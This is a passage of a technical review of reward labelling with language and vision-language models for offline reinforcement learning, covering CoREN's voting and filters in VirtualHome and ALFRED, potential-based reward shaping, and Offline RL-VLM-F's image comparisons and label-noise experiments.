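The other two printed examples have the same problem. In one, the agent's task is to enjoy some fruit on the couch, it can see only a picture frame, and the action being scored is "grab apple". The correct score is −2 because no apple is in view. The five prompts gave 2, 1, −2, −2 and 2. The structural check leaves only one of the −2s, so the result should be −2, but it is printed as 2. In the other example, the cat is already in the bathtub and the action is to find the bathtub again. The prompts gave −1, 2, −1, 2 and 2, so 2 wins the contextual vote, but the printed result is −1.

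Of the nine results in the three examples, one follows from the votes, four contradict them, and four come from tied votes. The printed result is the lower score in three of the ties and the higher score in the fourth, so no simple rule explains how they were settled. These may be errors in preparing the tables, and the program that labelled the training data may well have counted correctly. But anyone reimplementing CoREN would do better to start from the equations, and will need to choose a rule for ties.

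The labeller gave seven scores of 2 across the three examples, all of them wrong. The structural check removed four of these, along with one correct −2, and the temporal check removed one of the seven. Lee and colleagues presumably chose the examples to illustrate disagreement, so the proportions may not be typical.

### What five votes are worth

Suppose that the labeller gives the right score 70% of the time under each prompt. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five prompts are right is

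10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The true figure could be somewhat better, because two correct votes are also enough if the three wrong votes all differ. If errors were spread evenly over the other four scores, the correct score would win outright about 89% of the time.

But if the prompts are always right or wrong together, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single prompt. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, proves that the accuracy of a three-voter majority falls steadily between these two extremes as the voters' errors become more correlated. Under the same model of correlated errors, a majority of five voters, each right 70% of the time, is right 76% of the time at a correlation of 0.2 and 73% at 0.4. The trading signals had a correlation of 0.96, and the majority of three was right 59.9% of the time, compared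 with the 64.9% expected from independent signals.

A standard formula converts the correlation into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) · ρ]

where k is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. At the same correlation, five voters are worth about two.

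All five of CoREN's votes come from the same model. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the prompts led to the same error, but Kohli's experiments suggest that changing the prompt does little to make errors independent. When Kohli reworded the prompt for all nine judges, or listed the possible answers in reverse order, the effective number of votes hardly changed. Asking the judges to reason in writing lowered that number to 1.9 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. However, Kohli made each change for the whole panel at once, so these experiments don't directly measure the benefit of mixing prompts within a panel.

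*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested such a mixture on a single model with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Voting over eight attempts with the same prompt solved an average of 39.3 problems across 21 runs. Three different mixtures of four prompts solved 40, 40 and 38, which is within the normal variation between runs. Three of the prompts were weaker than the original when used alone, and adding a weaker prompt to the vote can cancel the benefit of variety. CoREN likewise gives its five prompts equal votes, including the one with the faulty reasoning example.

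However, CoREN's agents completed more tasks when the labeller used more prompts, and the printed examples contain plenty of disagreement, so the errors can't be fully correlated. But the sets of prompts differed in kind as well as number, and the agents' success also depended on the other checks and the learned weighting. Varied prompts may also help more with household scores than with mathematics, since examples that explain the scale can correct misunderstandings about what a 1 or a −1 means.

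### Errors that every prompt shares

An average correlation doesn't show whether errors are concentrated on particular kinds of question, which matters for the flowerpot. For example, the labeller might be right 85% of the time on 80% of questions, whatever the prompt, and only 10% of the time on the other 20%, which depend on facts about this particular home. Its average accuracy is again 70%. A majority vote over five prompts raises accuracy on the ordinary questions to 97% but lowers it on the local ones to about 1%. Overall accuracy is then 78%, and adding more prompts could not raise it above 80%.

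*Odds Law* (2026) states the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that a shared cause has made each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the labeller's common sense favours the balcony, adding prompts only makes a majority for the balcony more likely.

Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 50 answers per question from the same model. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three-quarters of a set of graduate-level science questions, and 48% of these confident answers were wrong. Fifty-three people had written their own prompts for the experiment,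 and the same confident errors often recurred across their prompts. Household chores are much easier than these questions, so the error rate should be far lower, but there is no reason to expect a model's errors about a home to change with the prompt.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer 16 times, and tested whether a measure of the variation between answers could distinguish these wrong answers from correct ones. On science questions, the measure scored 0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For errors that varied between attempts, it scored 0.88. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the consistent ones, so voting would miss a larger share of a stronger labeller's mistakes.

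Tan and colleagues found that adding signals from inside a second model that had read the answer helped more, substantially improving detection of the consistent errors. The two models they compared often differed in their consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

This favours the structural check over the other two. The contextual vote compares the labeller only with itself, and the temporal check has the labeller judge a plan assembled from its own scores. If the labeller wrongly treats putting an apple on a slice of bread the agent is holding as possible, it will probably also call a plan containing that step "possible". The structural check compares the labeller with GPT-4, another company's model, which may not make the same mistake.

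GPT-4 and Gemini may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. It also reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The 60% is compatible with the 9.6%, which also counts questions that the second model answered correctly or inconsistently. The labeller passes the check when GPT-4 and Gemini make the same mistake about a scene, but a correct answer can make it fail when only GPT-4 is wrong, as with the invisible cat.

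None of the three checks shows where the flowerpot is. If the labeller gives "go to balcony" a 2 under every prompt, the contextual vote is unanimous. The structural question covers only visible objects, and the flowerpot isn't in view yet. The temporal check tests whether going to the balcony, picking up the flowerpot and watering it would complete the task, and in most homes it would. Only the recorded outcomes show that this home is different, because the attempts that went to the living room succeeded. CoREN uses those outcomes when it combines the three scores.

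## CoREN: combining the filtered scores, and the results

After filtering, CoREN has a contextual, a structural and a temporal score for every recorded step. These scores can differ, so Lee and colleagues use the success flags to train a small network that sets how much each one counts.

### Three weights for every step

The network is a version of BERT, a language model from 2018 that reads text but doesn't write it. Its input is the instruction, the visible objects and the action, and its output is three weights. None of them is negative, and they sum to one. The reward for the step is the weighted average of the three scores:

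reward = w_C · r_C + w_S · r_S + w_T · r_T

The weights can differ from step to step. For instance, the network could rely on the structural score for searches and on the temporal score for putting things down.

Nobody knows the right weights, so the network has to learn them from whole trajectories. For a trajectory of H steps, training minimises

[(Σ γᵗ · rewardₜ) / (H · K) − α · flag]²

where K is the largest possible score, here 2. Dividing by H · K keeps the return between −1 and 1 however long the trajectory is. The constant α scales the flag, and Lee and colleagues don't give its value. The flag is 1 for a success. For a failure it is 0 in the main text and −1 in the appendix, which turns out to matter.

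### A book, a sofa and a bathtub

One of the household tasks is to take a book to the sofa and sit down. Suppose there are two three-step recordings of this task. In both, the agent grabs the book and then finds the sofa. In the third step, it sits down in the successful recording but goes to the bathtub in the failed one. The scores below are invented, and the example leaves out the discount and sets α to 1.

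| Step | Contextual | Structural | Temporal | Reward with equal weights | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab book (both recordings) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Find sofa (both recordings) | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sit on sofa (success only) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Find bathtub (failure only) | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With equal weights, the rewards in the successful recording add up to 3.67. Dividing by 3 · 2 gives 0.61, well below the target of 1. The failed recording comes to 0.5, and its target is 0. Training can raise the first figure by giving no weight to the temporal score for sitting down, and lower the second by giving no weight to the structural score for the bathtub. Both changes are correct, and neither requires anyone to label which score was wrong.

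"Find sofa" is harder because it occurs in both recordings. The successful recording fits best if the action's reward is 2, and the failed one if it is −1. The best compromise is 0.5, which leaves the two recordings at 0.75 and 0.25. So a good action gets a lower reward than it had under equal weights.

If failures count as −1 instead of 0, the failed recording has more influence, and the reward for "find sofa" drops to −1. Extra failures have a similar effect. With two failed recordings that begin the same way and a target of 0, the compromise falls from 0.5 to 0. Lee and colleagues may have avoided most of this, since they report using one successful and one failed trajectory to establish the sparse rewards. If they mean one of each per task, the network learned its weights from about 50 flags.

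### What the flags cannot correct

A weighted average can't be higher than the highest of the three scores or lower than the lowest, so when all three agree, the weights make no difference. This limits what CoREN can do about the flowerpot in the living room. If all three scores for "go to balcony" are 2, the reward is 2, even if every agent that went there failed. CoREN can then bring a failed recording closer to its target only by lowering the rewards of other steps on which the filters disagree, which can make those rewards less accurate. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the three scores differ.

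Even within the permitted range, one flag gives little information about individual steps. Under equal weights, the total reward for the failed recording above is 3 points too high. Lowering the reward for "find sofa" by 1 reduces the error exactly as much as lowering the reward for "find bathtub" by 1. Only the successful recording, which also contains "find sofa", shows that it is better to lower the reward for "find bathtub".

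Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, studied this kind of fit without a language model. Their network assigns a reward to each step so that the sum matches the trajectory's return. They call the problem "ill-posed", because there are far fewer trajectories than steps, and some solutions fit the returns well but are of little use for training an agent. To address this, they estimate each return from a random subset of the steps, which in effect penalizes rewards that vary a lot within a trajectory. If the subset is a single step and all trajectories are equally long, each step gets the average return of the trajectories it appears in, divided by their length.

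CoREN relies on the labeller's scores rather than such a penalty. The scores rule out most of the possible solutions before the fit begins. The training data also help, because each failed trajectory is a successful one with random actions inserted, so the two differ mainly at the inserted mistake. Recordings from a real robot rarely come in such pairs, so credit would be harder to assign.

Even unlimited data would leave some ambiguity about the reward, but it would be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that knowing the exact return of every trajectory possible from the start doesn't determine the reward of every step. Steps that can't be reached may have any reward. The other rewards can vary only by a transformation called potential shaping, which never changes which policy is best.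 But CoREN's network is trained on the outcomes of only a few trajectories, and many of the reward functions that fit them would favour a different policy.

### Potential-based rewards

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards are safe. Let r be the true reward and F a bonus added to help the agent learn. The bonus is potential-based if it has the form

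F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before the action, s′ the situation after it, and Φ any function that assigns a number to each situation. The agent gains when it moves to a situation with a higher Φ and pays when it moves back.

The proof takes the standard equation for the value of the best policy,

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

averaged over the situations that may follow. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γ · Φ(s′) on the right, gives

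Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = r + F + γ · max [Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]

This is the same equation with r + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the value. The bonus lowers the value of every action in a given situation by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best action either. Ng and colleagues showed that any other change can make a worse policy look best, unless we know more about the environment.

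Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, somebody adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the rider can gain 1 by going forward and back, and can repeat this forever. A potential-based bonus would also subtract 3 for each move back, so the round trip would total −2, as it did without the bonus. Klassen quotes a similar result from a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards the goal without penalising it for heading away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

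CoREN's rewards replace the success flag instead of adding to it, but the same question arises because the agent should still prefer the policy that succeeds most often. The rewards are not potential-based. An agent at the shelf can finish the cereal task in five more actions, and a labeller that follows the scale correctly gives each one a reward of 2. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Lee and colleagues used, these rewards total 9.8. The agent could instead go to the bathtub for −1 and return to the shelf for 2, since returning is again the right next action. If it could repeat this without limit, its discounted total would be about 49.

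The weighting network wouldn't necessarily detect the problem. It fits the average reward per step, and the loop averages 0.5, a normalised return of 0.25, which is fairly close to the target of 0 for a failure. But the agent maximises the sum of the rewards. A limit on the length of an attempt would reduce the total reward available from the loop, and an offline agent might never learn the loop if the recordings contain no way back from the bathtub. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of their agents' failures were loops like this.

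A labeller could provide safe rewards if it scored situations instead of actions and the agent received the discounted change in the score. Klassen notes that the ideal score, Φ, is the situation's value under the best policy, because that makes learning easy. An estimate of how much of the task is done would be a reasonable approximation.

### Training the agent in VirtualHome

In VirtualHome, an agent does household chores by choosing high-level actions. For example, it selects "grab cereal", and the simulator carries out the action. The full benchmark has 292 household tasks in 6,201 environments, according to *HISR* (2026), a paper on training language models as agents. Lee and colleagues used 25 tasks in one house with four rooms. Their 58 actions combine objects with eight behaviours: find, grab, open, close, sit, put, put in and switch on.

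All of the roughly 8,000 trajectories were produced from one expert trajectory per task. A language model also rewrote the instructions so that the data covered many ways of asking for the same task.

The agent itself is a network with 117 million parameters, adapted from GPT-2, an early language model. It has 58 outputs, each an estimate of Q for one action. Training combines CQL's penalty on high values for unrecorded actions with double DQN, a variant of Q-learning that uses two copies of the network:

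target = r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a*)

The first copy picks the next action, and the second, which changes more slowly, estimates its value. If the first copy overrates an action by chance, the second will often give it a lower estimate. After training, the agent runs without the labeller, so it is much faster and needs much less compute than a large language model that chooses every action.

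The test used 250 new instructions. Each task had five detailed instructions, which listed the steps, and five abstract ones, which only hinted at the aim. The agent succeeded if it met every condition of the task.

### Results on familiar tasks

Lee and colleagues compared CoREN with four agents trained on the same recordings but with different rewards. The first used self-consistency, which takes the most common of three scores sampled from a single reasoning prompt. The second used an offline version of Lafite-RL, the third used an offline version of Kwon and colleagues' method, and the fourth used only success flags. They also tested three methods in which a language model controls the agent directly. ProgPrompt has the model write its plan as a short program, SayCan combines the model's choice of action with an estimate of what is feasible, and LLM-Planner includes similar expert trajectories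 in the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of instructions completed, with detailed instructions before the slash and abstract ones after it. The middle column is for a version of VirtualHome with objects in new places, and ALFRED is a second household simulator.

| Agent | VirtualHome | VirtualHome, objects moved | ALFRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoREN | 66.4 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 45.0 | 72.0 / 56.8 |
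| Self-consistency | 43.2 / 40.8 | 35.4 / 31.3 | 32.8 / 30.4 |
| Lafite-RL | 30.4 / 17.6 | 2.5 / 0.0 | 8.0 / 39.2 |
| Kwon and colleagues' method | 20.0 / 4.0 | 15.0 / 3.8 | 46.4 / 14.4 |
| Success flags alone | 5.6 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 5.2 |
| ProgPrompt with Gemini | 72.8 / 32.0 | 25.0 / 14.6 | 68.8 / 48.0 |
| SayCan with Gemini | 72.0 / 6.9 | 12.5 / 0.0 | 81.6 / 52.4 |
| LLM-Planner with Gemini | 55.2 / 2.1 | 45.8 / 0.0 | 44.4 / 15.7 |

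CoREN's lead over the other trained agents is large. In the original home it completed 83 of the 125 detailed instructions, against 54 for self-consistency and 7 for success flags alone. Lee and colleagues give no error bars and don't say how many times they trained each agent. CoREN's percentages correspond to whole numbers of instructions, which suggests a single run. If the instructions were independent trials, a success rate near 60% would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the 23-point lead over self-consistency would be nearly four times the standard error of the difference. But the five instructions for a task are probably not independent. If an agent always passed or failed all five together, there would be only 25 trials and the lead would be about 1.7 standard errors. CoREN also came first among the trained agents in every column, for both kinds of instruction, which is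 more reassuring than the size of any one gap.

All 25 test tasks also appear in the training data, each with an expert solution, so the test measures whether the agent can recognise a familiar task described in new words. It doesn't show whether CoREN's rewards help with a new task.

The overlap also complicates the comparison with language models that act directly. In the original home, ProgPrompt and SayCan with Gemini did slightly better than CoREN on detailed instructions, while LLM-Planner did worse. All three did much worse than CoREN on abstract instructions, but some of these instructions leave out information needed to succeed. One asks the agent to enjoy a fruit while sitting on the couch, but it counts as completed only if the agent sits down holding both the apple and the bananas. An agent trained on the task can know this, but a language model that picks up an apple and sits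 down fails even though it has done what the instruction asks. Lee and colleagues credit CoREN's steadier results to the many rewritten instructions in its training data.

### Moving the objects

In the experiment closest to the flowerpot problem, Lee and colleagues tested whether the weighting can adapt to a particular home. They changed the locations of objects, such as moving an apple from a desk into the fridge, and changed the success flags on some of the recorded trajectories to match the new layout. Then they retrained the weighting network without querying the labeller again, and used the resulting rewards to train the agent.

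CoREN completed 60.0% of detailed and 45.0% of abstract instructions in the rearranged home. The drop from 66.4% and 57.6% is fairly small, but the two tests aren't strictly comparable because only eight of the 25 tasks could be set up in the new layout. The other trained agents did worse, but all except the one with success flags alone received no information about the move and kept their old policies. Lee and colleagues don't report results for an agent trained on CoREN's old weights, which would have shown how much the retraining contributed.

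The detailed instructions also reveal part of the answer, because they mention where the object now is. The abstract ones are the better test, and CoREN led self-consistency by 14 points on them. The tests were small, however. The percentages fit 24 detailed and 18 abstract successes out of 40 each for CoREN, which had updated rewards, and 17 and 15 out of 48 for self-consistency, which had no knowledge of the move. The two agents therefore probably faced different numbers of instructions. Lee and colleagues mention both five and six instructions per task.

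Labelling is harder in ALFRED than in VirtualHome because a good score depends on the layout of the house. In VirtualHome, "find fridge" works from anywhere, but in ALFRED the agent must first go to the kitchen. Using the same prompts, CoREN again did better than the other trained agents, and after objects were moved it completed 66.7% of detailed and 62.2% of abstract instructions. The baselines' results were erratic, which is another reason to want repeated runs. Lafite-RL did nearly five times as well on abstract instructions as on detailed ones, though in VirtualHome it had done better on detailed ones. Self-consistency's success rate on detailed instructions fell from 32.8% to zero when objects were moved.

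### Which parts of CoREN do the work

Lee and colleagues retrained the agent with some of the filters removed, and with simpler ways of combining all three scores.

| Scores used | Detailed | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Structural | 52.0% | 45.6% |
| Temporal | 45.6% | 41.6% |
| Contextual and structural | 64.8% | 52.0% |
| Structural and temporal | 57.6% | 50.4% |
| Contextual and temporal | 53.6% | 51.2% |
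| All three, plain average | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| All three, majority vote | 60.8% | 55.2% |
| All three, learned weights | 66.4% | 57.6% |

With only one filter, its weight has to be 1, so the success flags don't affect the rewards, which come entirely from the labeller. The results are then close to those of self-consistency. The structural score did best on detailed instructions, as one might expect, since it is the only filter that uses another company's model. The contextual score did slightly better on abstract instructions. None of these differences exceeds eight instructions out of 125.

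Pairs of filters do better than single ones. Once the other two filters are in place, the temporal check adds only two detailed instructions and seven abstract ones, so someone with a limited budget could reasonably leave it out.

Learned weights beat a plain average by 13 to 14 points. Averaging handles conflicting scores poorly. For example, −2, −2 and 2 average to −0.67, which is only mildly negative even though two of the filters rate the action as impossible. A majority vote gives −2. Voting needs no success flags, and it completed seven fewer detailed instructions and three fewer abstract ones than the learned weights. Most of CoREN's success in the original home therefore doesn't depend on the flags, and the evidence that they help is weak.

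The number of prompts made a bigger difference. On detailed instructions, agents succeeded 36.8% of the time when the labeller used one prompt, 50.4% with three, 66.4% with five and 69.6% with seven. With a single prompt there is nothing to vote on, and the equations don't cover what happens if a check rejects that prompt and leaves no score.

These figures also allow a fairer comparison with self-consistency, which had only three scores per action. With three prompts, CoREN leads it by 7 points instead of 23, so much of the reported gap comes from querying the labeller more often and in more ways. The extra queries are needed only once, while preparing the data.

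### Two missing comparisons

The experiments don't include behaviour cloning, an obvious baseline for these recordings because the success flags identify 25 expert trajectories, one for every task in the test. A policy trained to imitate just those trajectories, with the same rewritten instructions, would need no labeller or value estimates. The drift that usually weakens cloned policies may be slight over half a dozen high-level actions. Training with CQL on success flags alone is a weak substitute because the agent has to learn the value of each action from very rare rewards. CoREN's results therefore show that its rewards are better than other automatic rewards for offline RL, but not whether a task with an expert recording needs rewards at all.

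Lee and colleagues also never compare their step rewards with correct ones. They measure how often the trained agent succeeds, which depends on the labels, the weighting, the recordings and CQL together. A direct check would have been fairly easy, because the expert trajectories show which action deserved a 2 and the inserted actions are known mistakes. Lee and colleagues could have counted how often each filter corrected a wrong score or made a right one wrong. Kwon and colleagues had made such a count for their labels the year before.

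Another possible reference is the outcome of continuing from each step. *STeCa* (2025), which trains language models to act in VirtualHome, estimates step rewards this way, using five sampled continuations. The method needs a live simulator, so it can't replace an offline labeller, but it could have been used to test one. Inserting random actions may also make labelling look easier than it is. A trip to the bathtub during a cereal task is obviously wrong, but real agents often make more plausible mistakes, like looking for a flowerpot on the balcony.

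### Other labellers, and images

CoREN's performance depends heavily on which model does the scoring. On detailed instructions, the agent's success rate was 66.4% with Gemini 1.0 Pro and 65.6% with GPT-4 Turbo, but only 16.8% with PaLM, an older Google model, and 12.0% with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On abstract instructions, the success rate was 57.6% with Gemini but only 40.8% with GPT-4 Turbo. One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the answer key for the structural check, and GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, is likely to make the same mistakes, which the check would then miss. Another is that GPT-4 Turbo ran at a lower temperature, 0.5 instead of 0.7, which would make its errors less varied. Neither explanation has been tested.

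Llama 3's poor result is odd because the same small model completed 68.0% of detailed instructions when it controlled the agent itself through ProgPrompt. Acting may have been easier because ProgPrompt received the exact conditions under which each action is possible, while CoREN's labeller had to infer them. Giving the labeller known facts like these might help a small model as much as further voting.

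Lee and colleagues also tried a labeller that used images of the scene instead of a list of object names. Averaged over both kinds of instruction, success fell from 62.0% to 26.0%, and was similar, at 23.2%, when a majority vote replaced the learned weights. The filters evidently couldn't make up for a labeller that misread the scene. Lee and colleagues suspect that the image-reading models of the time represented household scenes too poorly for this kind of reasoning.

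That result is from 2024 and is probably weak evidence about current models. It matters because most robot recordings are video with no list of visible objects. In *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an image-reading model describes what changed between frames, then scores each action from 0 to 10. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) returns to ALFRED with a model trained specifically to estimate progress. It uses the model's estimates as rewards for an agent that learns live on tasks of up to five steps.

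## Offline RL-VLM-F: learning a reward from compared images

CoREN's agents did much worse when the labeller had to score their actions from images. Venkataraman and colleagues gave the labeller the simpler job of picking which of two images is closer to the goal. Their system, Offline RL-VLM-F, needs only recordings with images and a short description of the task, not a list of objects or possible actions. It adapts a method for live training that Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RL-VLM-F*.

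### Describing first, then choosing

In RL-VLM-F, a simulated robot practises a task while a program stores images of its attempts. At intervals, the program draws random pairs of stored images and sends each pair to a VLM with two prompts. In response to the first, the VLM describes each image and says whether the two differ in achieving the goal. The second prompt repeats the questions, includes the VLM's answers, and requests a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the answers were inconclusive or found no difference. Only the description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer", changes between tasks. On three of four tasks, agents did better with these two prompts than with a single prompt that combined them.

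Wang and colleagues discard every pair labelled −1, whereas *Motif* counted "neither" as half a vote for each side. The −1 label covers both real ties and images the VLM couldn't interpret. Discarding these pairs loses the real ties, but half votes would have trained the reward model to treat the images the VLM couldn't interpret as equally good.

The experiments also tested comparisons against direct scores, where the VLM gave each image a score from 0 to 1 and a reward model learned to predict it. Comparisons produced better agents on all seven tasks, which included balancing a pole, moving objects with a robot arm, and handling cloth, rope and water. In the drawer-opening task, the reward model trained on scores output 0 for every image, probably because most of the VLM's scores were 0. Comparing images can distinguish a closed drawer from a half-open one even when both would score 0.

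On every task except folding cloth, agents trained with the VLM's comparisons did at least as well as agents trained with comparisons computed from the simulator's reward. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. The simulator's reward for that task includes points for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference.

The learned reward rose and fell many times along an expert trajectory, although in two of the three tasks examined it was highest when the task was most complete. The images were easier to judge than most robot recordings because Wang and colleagues pointed the camera at the target object and made the robot arm transparent, so it couldn't block the view. With real recordings, somebody would have to edit the robot out of each image.

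### What the reward model adds

Offline RL-VLM-F keeps the two prompts but draws its image pairs from existing recordings. It fits a reward model to the answers, then uses that model to label every step with a reward for IQL.

The reward model extends a small number of the VLM's answers to the whole dataset. In an experiment with a dressing robot, the recordings contained 26,158 steps, which make about 342 million possible pairs. Venkataraman and colleagues queried the VLM on 4,000 pairs, so it saw at most 8,000 of the images, and the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest.

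The reward network can also average out labeling mistakes. Random errors shrink the reward gap that the Bradley–Terry model fits between two images, but they reverse it only when more than half the labels for that pair are wrong. The vision-language model rarely labels the same pair twice, but the network tends to give similar images similar rewards, so labels for similar pairs have much the same effect as repeated labels for one pair.

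The reward model doesn't have to use the same input as the labeller, either. In the dressing experiment, the VLM compared ordinary camera images, while the reward model and the policy used point clouds, which are sets of points in space measured by a depth camera. A reward model fitted to direct scores instead of comparisons would also have these advantages.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already built a similar offline pipeline with people as the labellers. Because human answers are expensive, they trained several reward models and asked about the pair that split the models most evenly. This was the pair with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that favour the first option. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze, and the labeller preferred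 anticlockwise circuits. The trained agent circled the maze continuously, although no recording contained a complete circuit. VLM answers are cheap enough that Venkataraman and colleagues could draw pairs at random.

### Results on good and bad recordings

Venkataraman and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks, each with recordings of random, medium and expert quality. In every case, they also ran IQL with the simulator's true reward and with a constant reward equal to the dataset's average. The constant reward gives no information about which steps were good, so any advantage over an agent trained with it must come from the labels.

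The figures for Open Drawer and Soccer are success rates. Those for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and Straighten Rope are returns. Higher returns are better, which in CartPole means closer to zero. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Recordings | True reward | VLM comparisons | Constant reward | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer | Random | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
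| | Medium | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| | Expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soccer | Random | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| | Medium | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | Expert | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| CartPole | Random | −94 | −213 | −2,538 | −1,817 |
| | Medium | −99 | −145 | −237 | −165 |
| | Expert | −84 | −79 | −81 | −79 |
| Straighten Rope | Random | 20.9 | 16.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| | Medium | 14.3 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
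| | Expert | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

The labels are most useful on random recordings. The learned reward closes 90% of the gap between the constant and the true reward on Open Drawer, 95% on CartPole, and about 65% on the other two tasks. The Soccer result is the least certain, because the variation between runs was about as large as the gap between the learned and the constant reward.

On expert recordings, all the rewards do about equally well, so these rows can't show whether the labels are useful. Shin and colleagues found the same in many standard offline benchmarks, where a constant reward worked as well as the true one. On medium recordings, the VLM's labels clearly help only in CartPole. In Open Drawer, they barely beat the constant reward, and behaviour cloning does slightly better than both.

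Oddly, the system often does better with random recordings than with medium ones. Venkataraman and colleagues suggest that the medium recordings contain less exploration and so cover fewer situations. The labels are probably not the cause, since training with the true reward gives the same pattern in all four tasks. Better labels would hardly have helped with the medium recordings of the rope. There, training with the true reward gave a return of only 14.3, while a diffusion policy, an imitation method that generates actions by gradually removing noise, reached 20.3.

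The simulations tested only part of the pipeline, because Venkataraman and colleagues reused comparisons that Gemini 1.0 Pro had made for RL-VLM-F. Wang and colleagues had saved these at intervals during live training, for example after every 25th query, so the image pairs came from agents that were still learning, not from the recordings that needed rewards. The simulations show that a reward model can transfer to images from another source. But pairs drawn from a narrow set of recordings might be harder to judge, and without live training there would be no saved labels to reuse.

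### Flipping the labels

To test how many wrong labels the system can tolerate, Venkataraman and colleagues replaced the VLM with a labeller that used the true reward, then flipped its answers at random with probability 25%, 50% or 75%. In another test, flips were more likely the closer the two states were to each other. The first column of results repeats the scores for training directly on the true reward.

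| Task | Recordings | True reward | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | Errors mostly on similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Medium | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | Expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Soccer | Random | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| | Medium | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| | Expert | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
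| CartPole | Random | −94 | −90 | −2,678 | −2,382 | −215 |
| | Medium | −99 | −99 | −260 | −774 | −651 |
| | Expert | −84 | −79 | −80 | −117 | −86 |
| Straighten Rope | Random | 20.9 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 17.6 |
| | Medium | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| | Expert | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that the system is robust to 25% wrong labels. Their results support this for CartPole, most of the rope results, and Open Drawer with random or expert recordings. But with medium recordings of the drawer, the success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.52, below the 0.84 that a constant reward achieves on the same data. In Soccer, the success rate halves on random recordings and drops from 0.42 to 0.26 on expert ones. The table has no column for comparisons without errors, so some of these losses may come from using comparisons rather than from the wrong labels.

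At 50%, the labels contain no information about the task, and performance on CartPole with random recordings collapses as expected. Open Drawer still reaches 0.51 on random recordings, compared with 0.19 for a constant reward. A reward model trained on random labels isn't constant, because it fits some of the noise, and perhaps that noise happened to help in this task. At 75%, most labels favour the worse image, so the learned reward should be reversed. Agents trained on expert recordings of Open Drawer still succeed 92% of the time, because nearly all the recorded behaviour is worth imitating.

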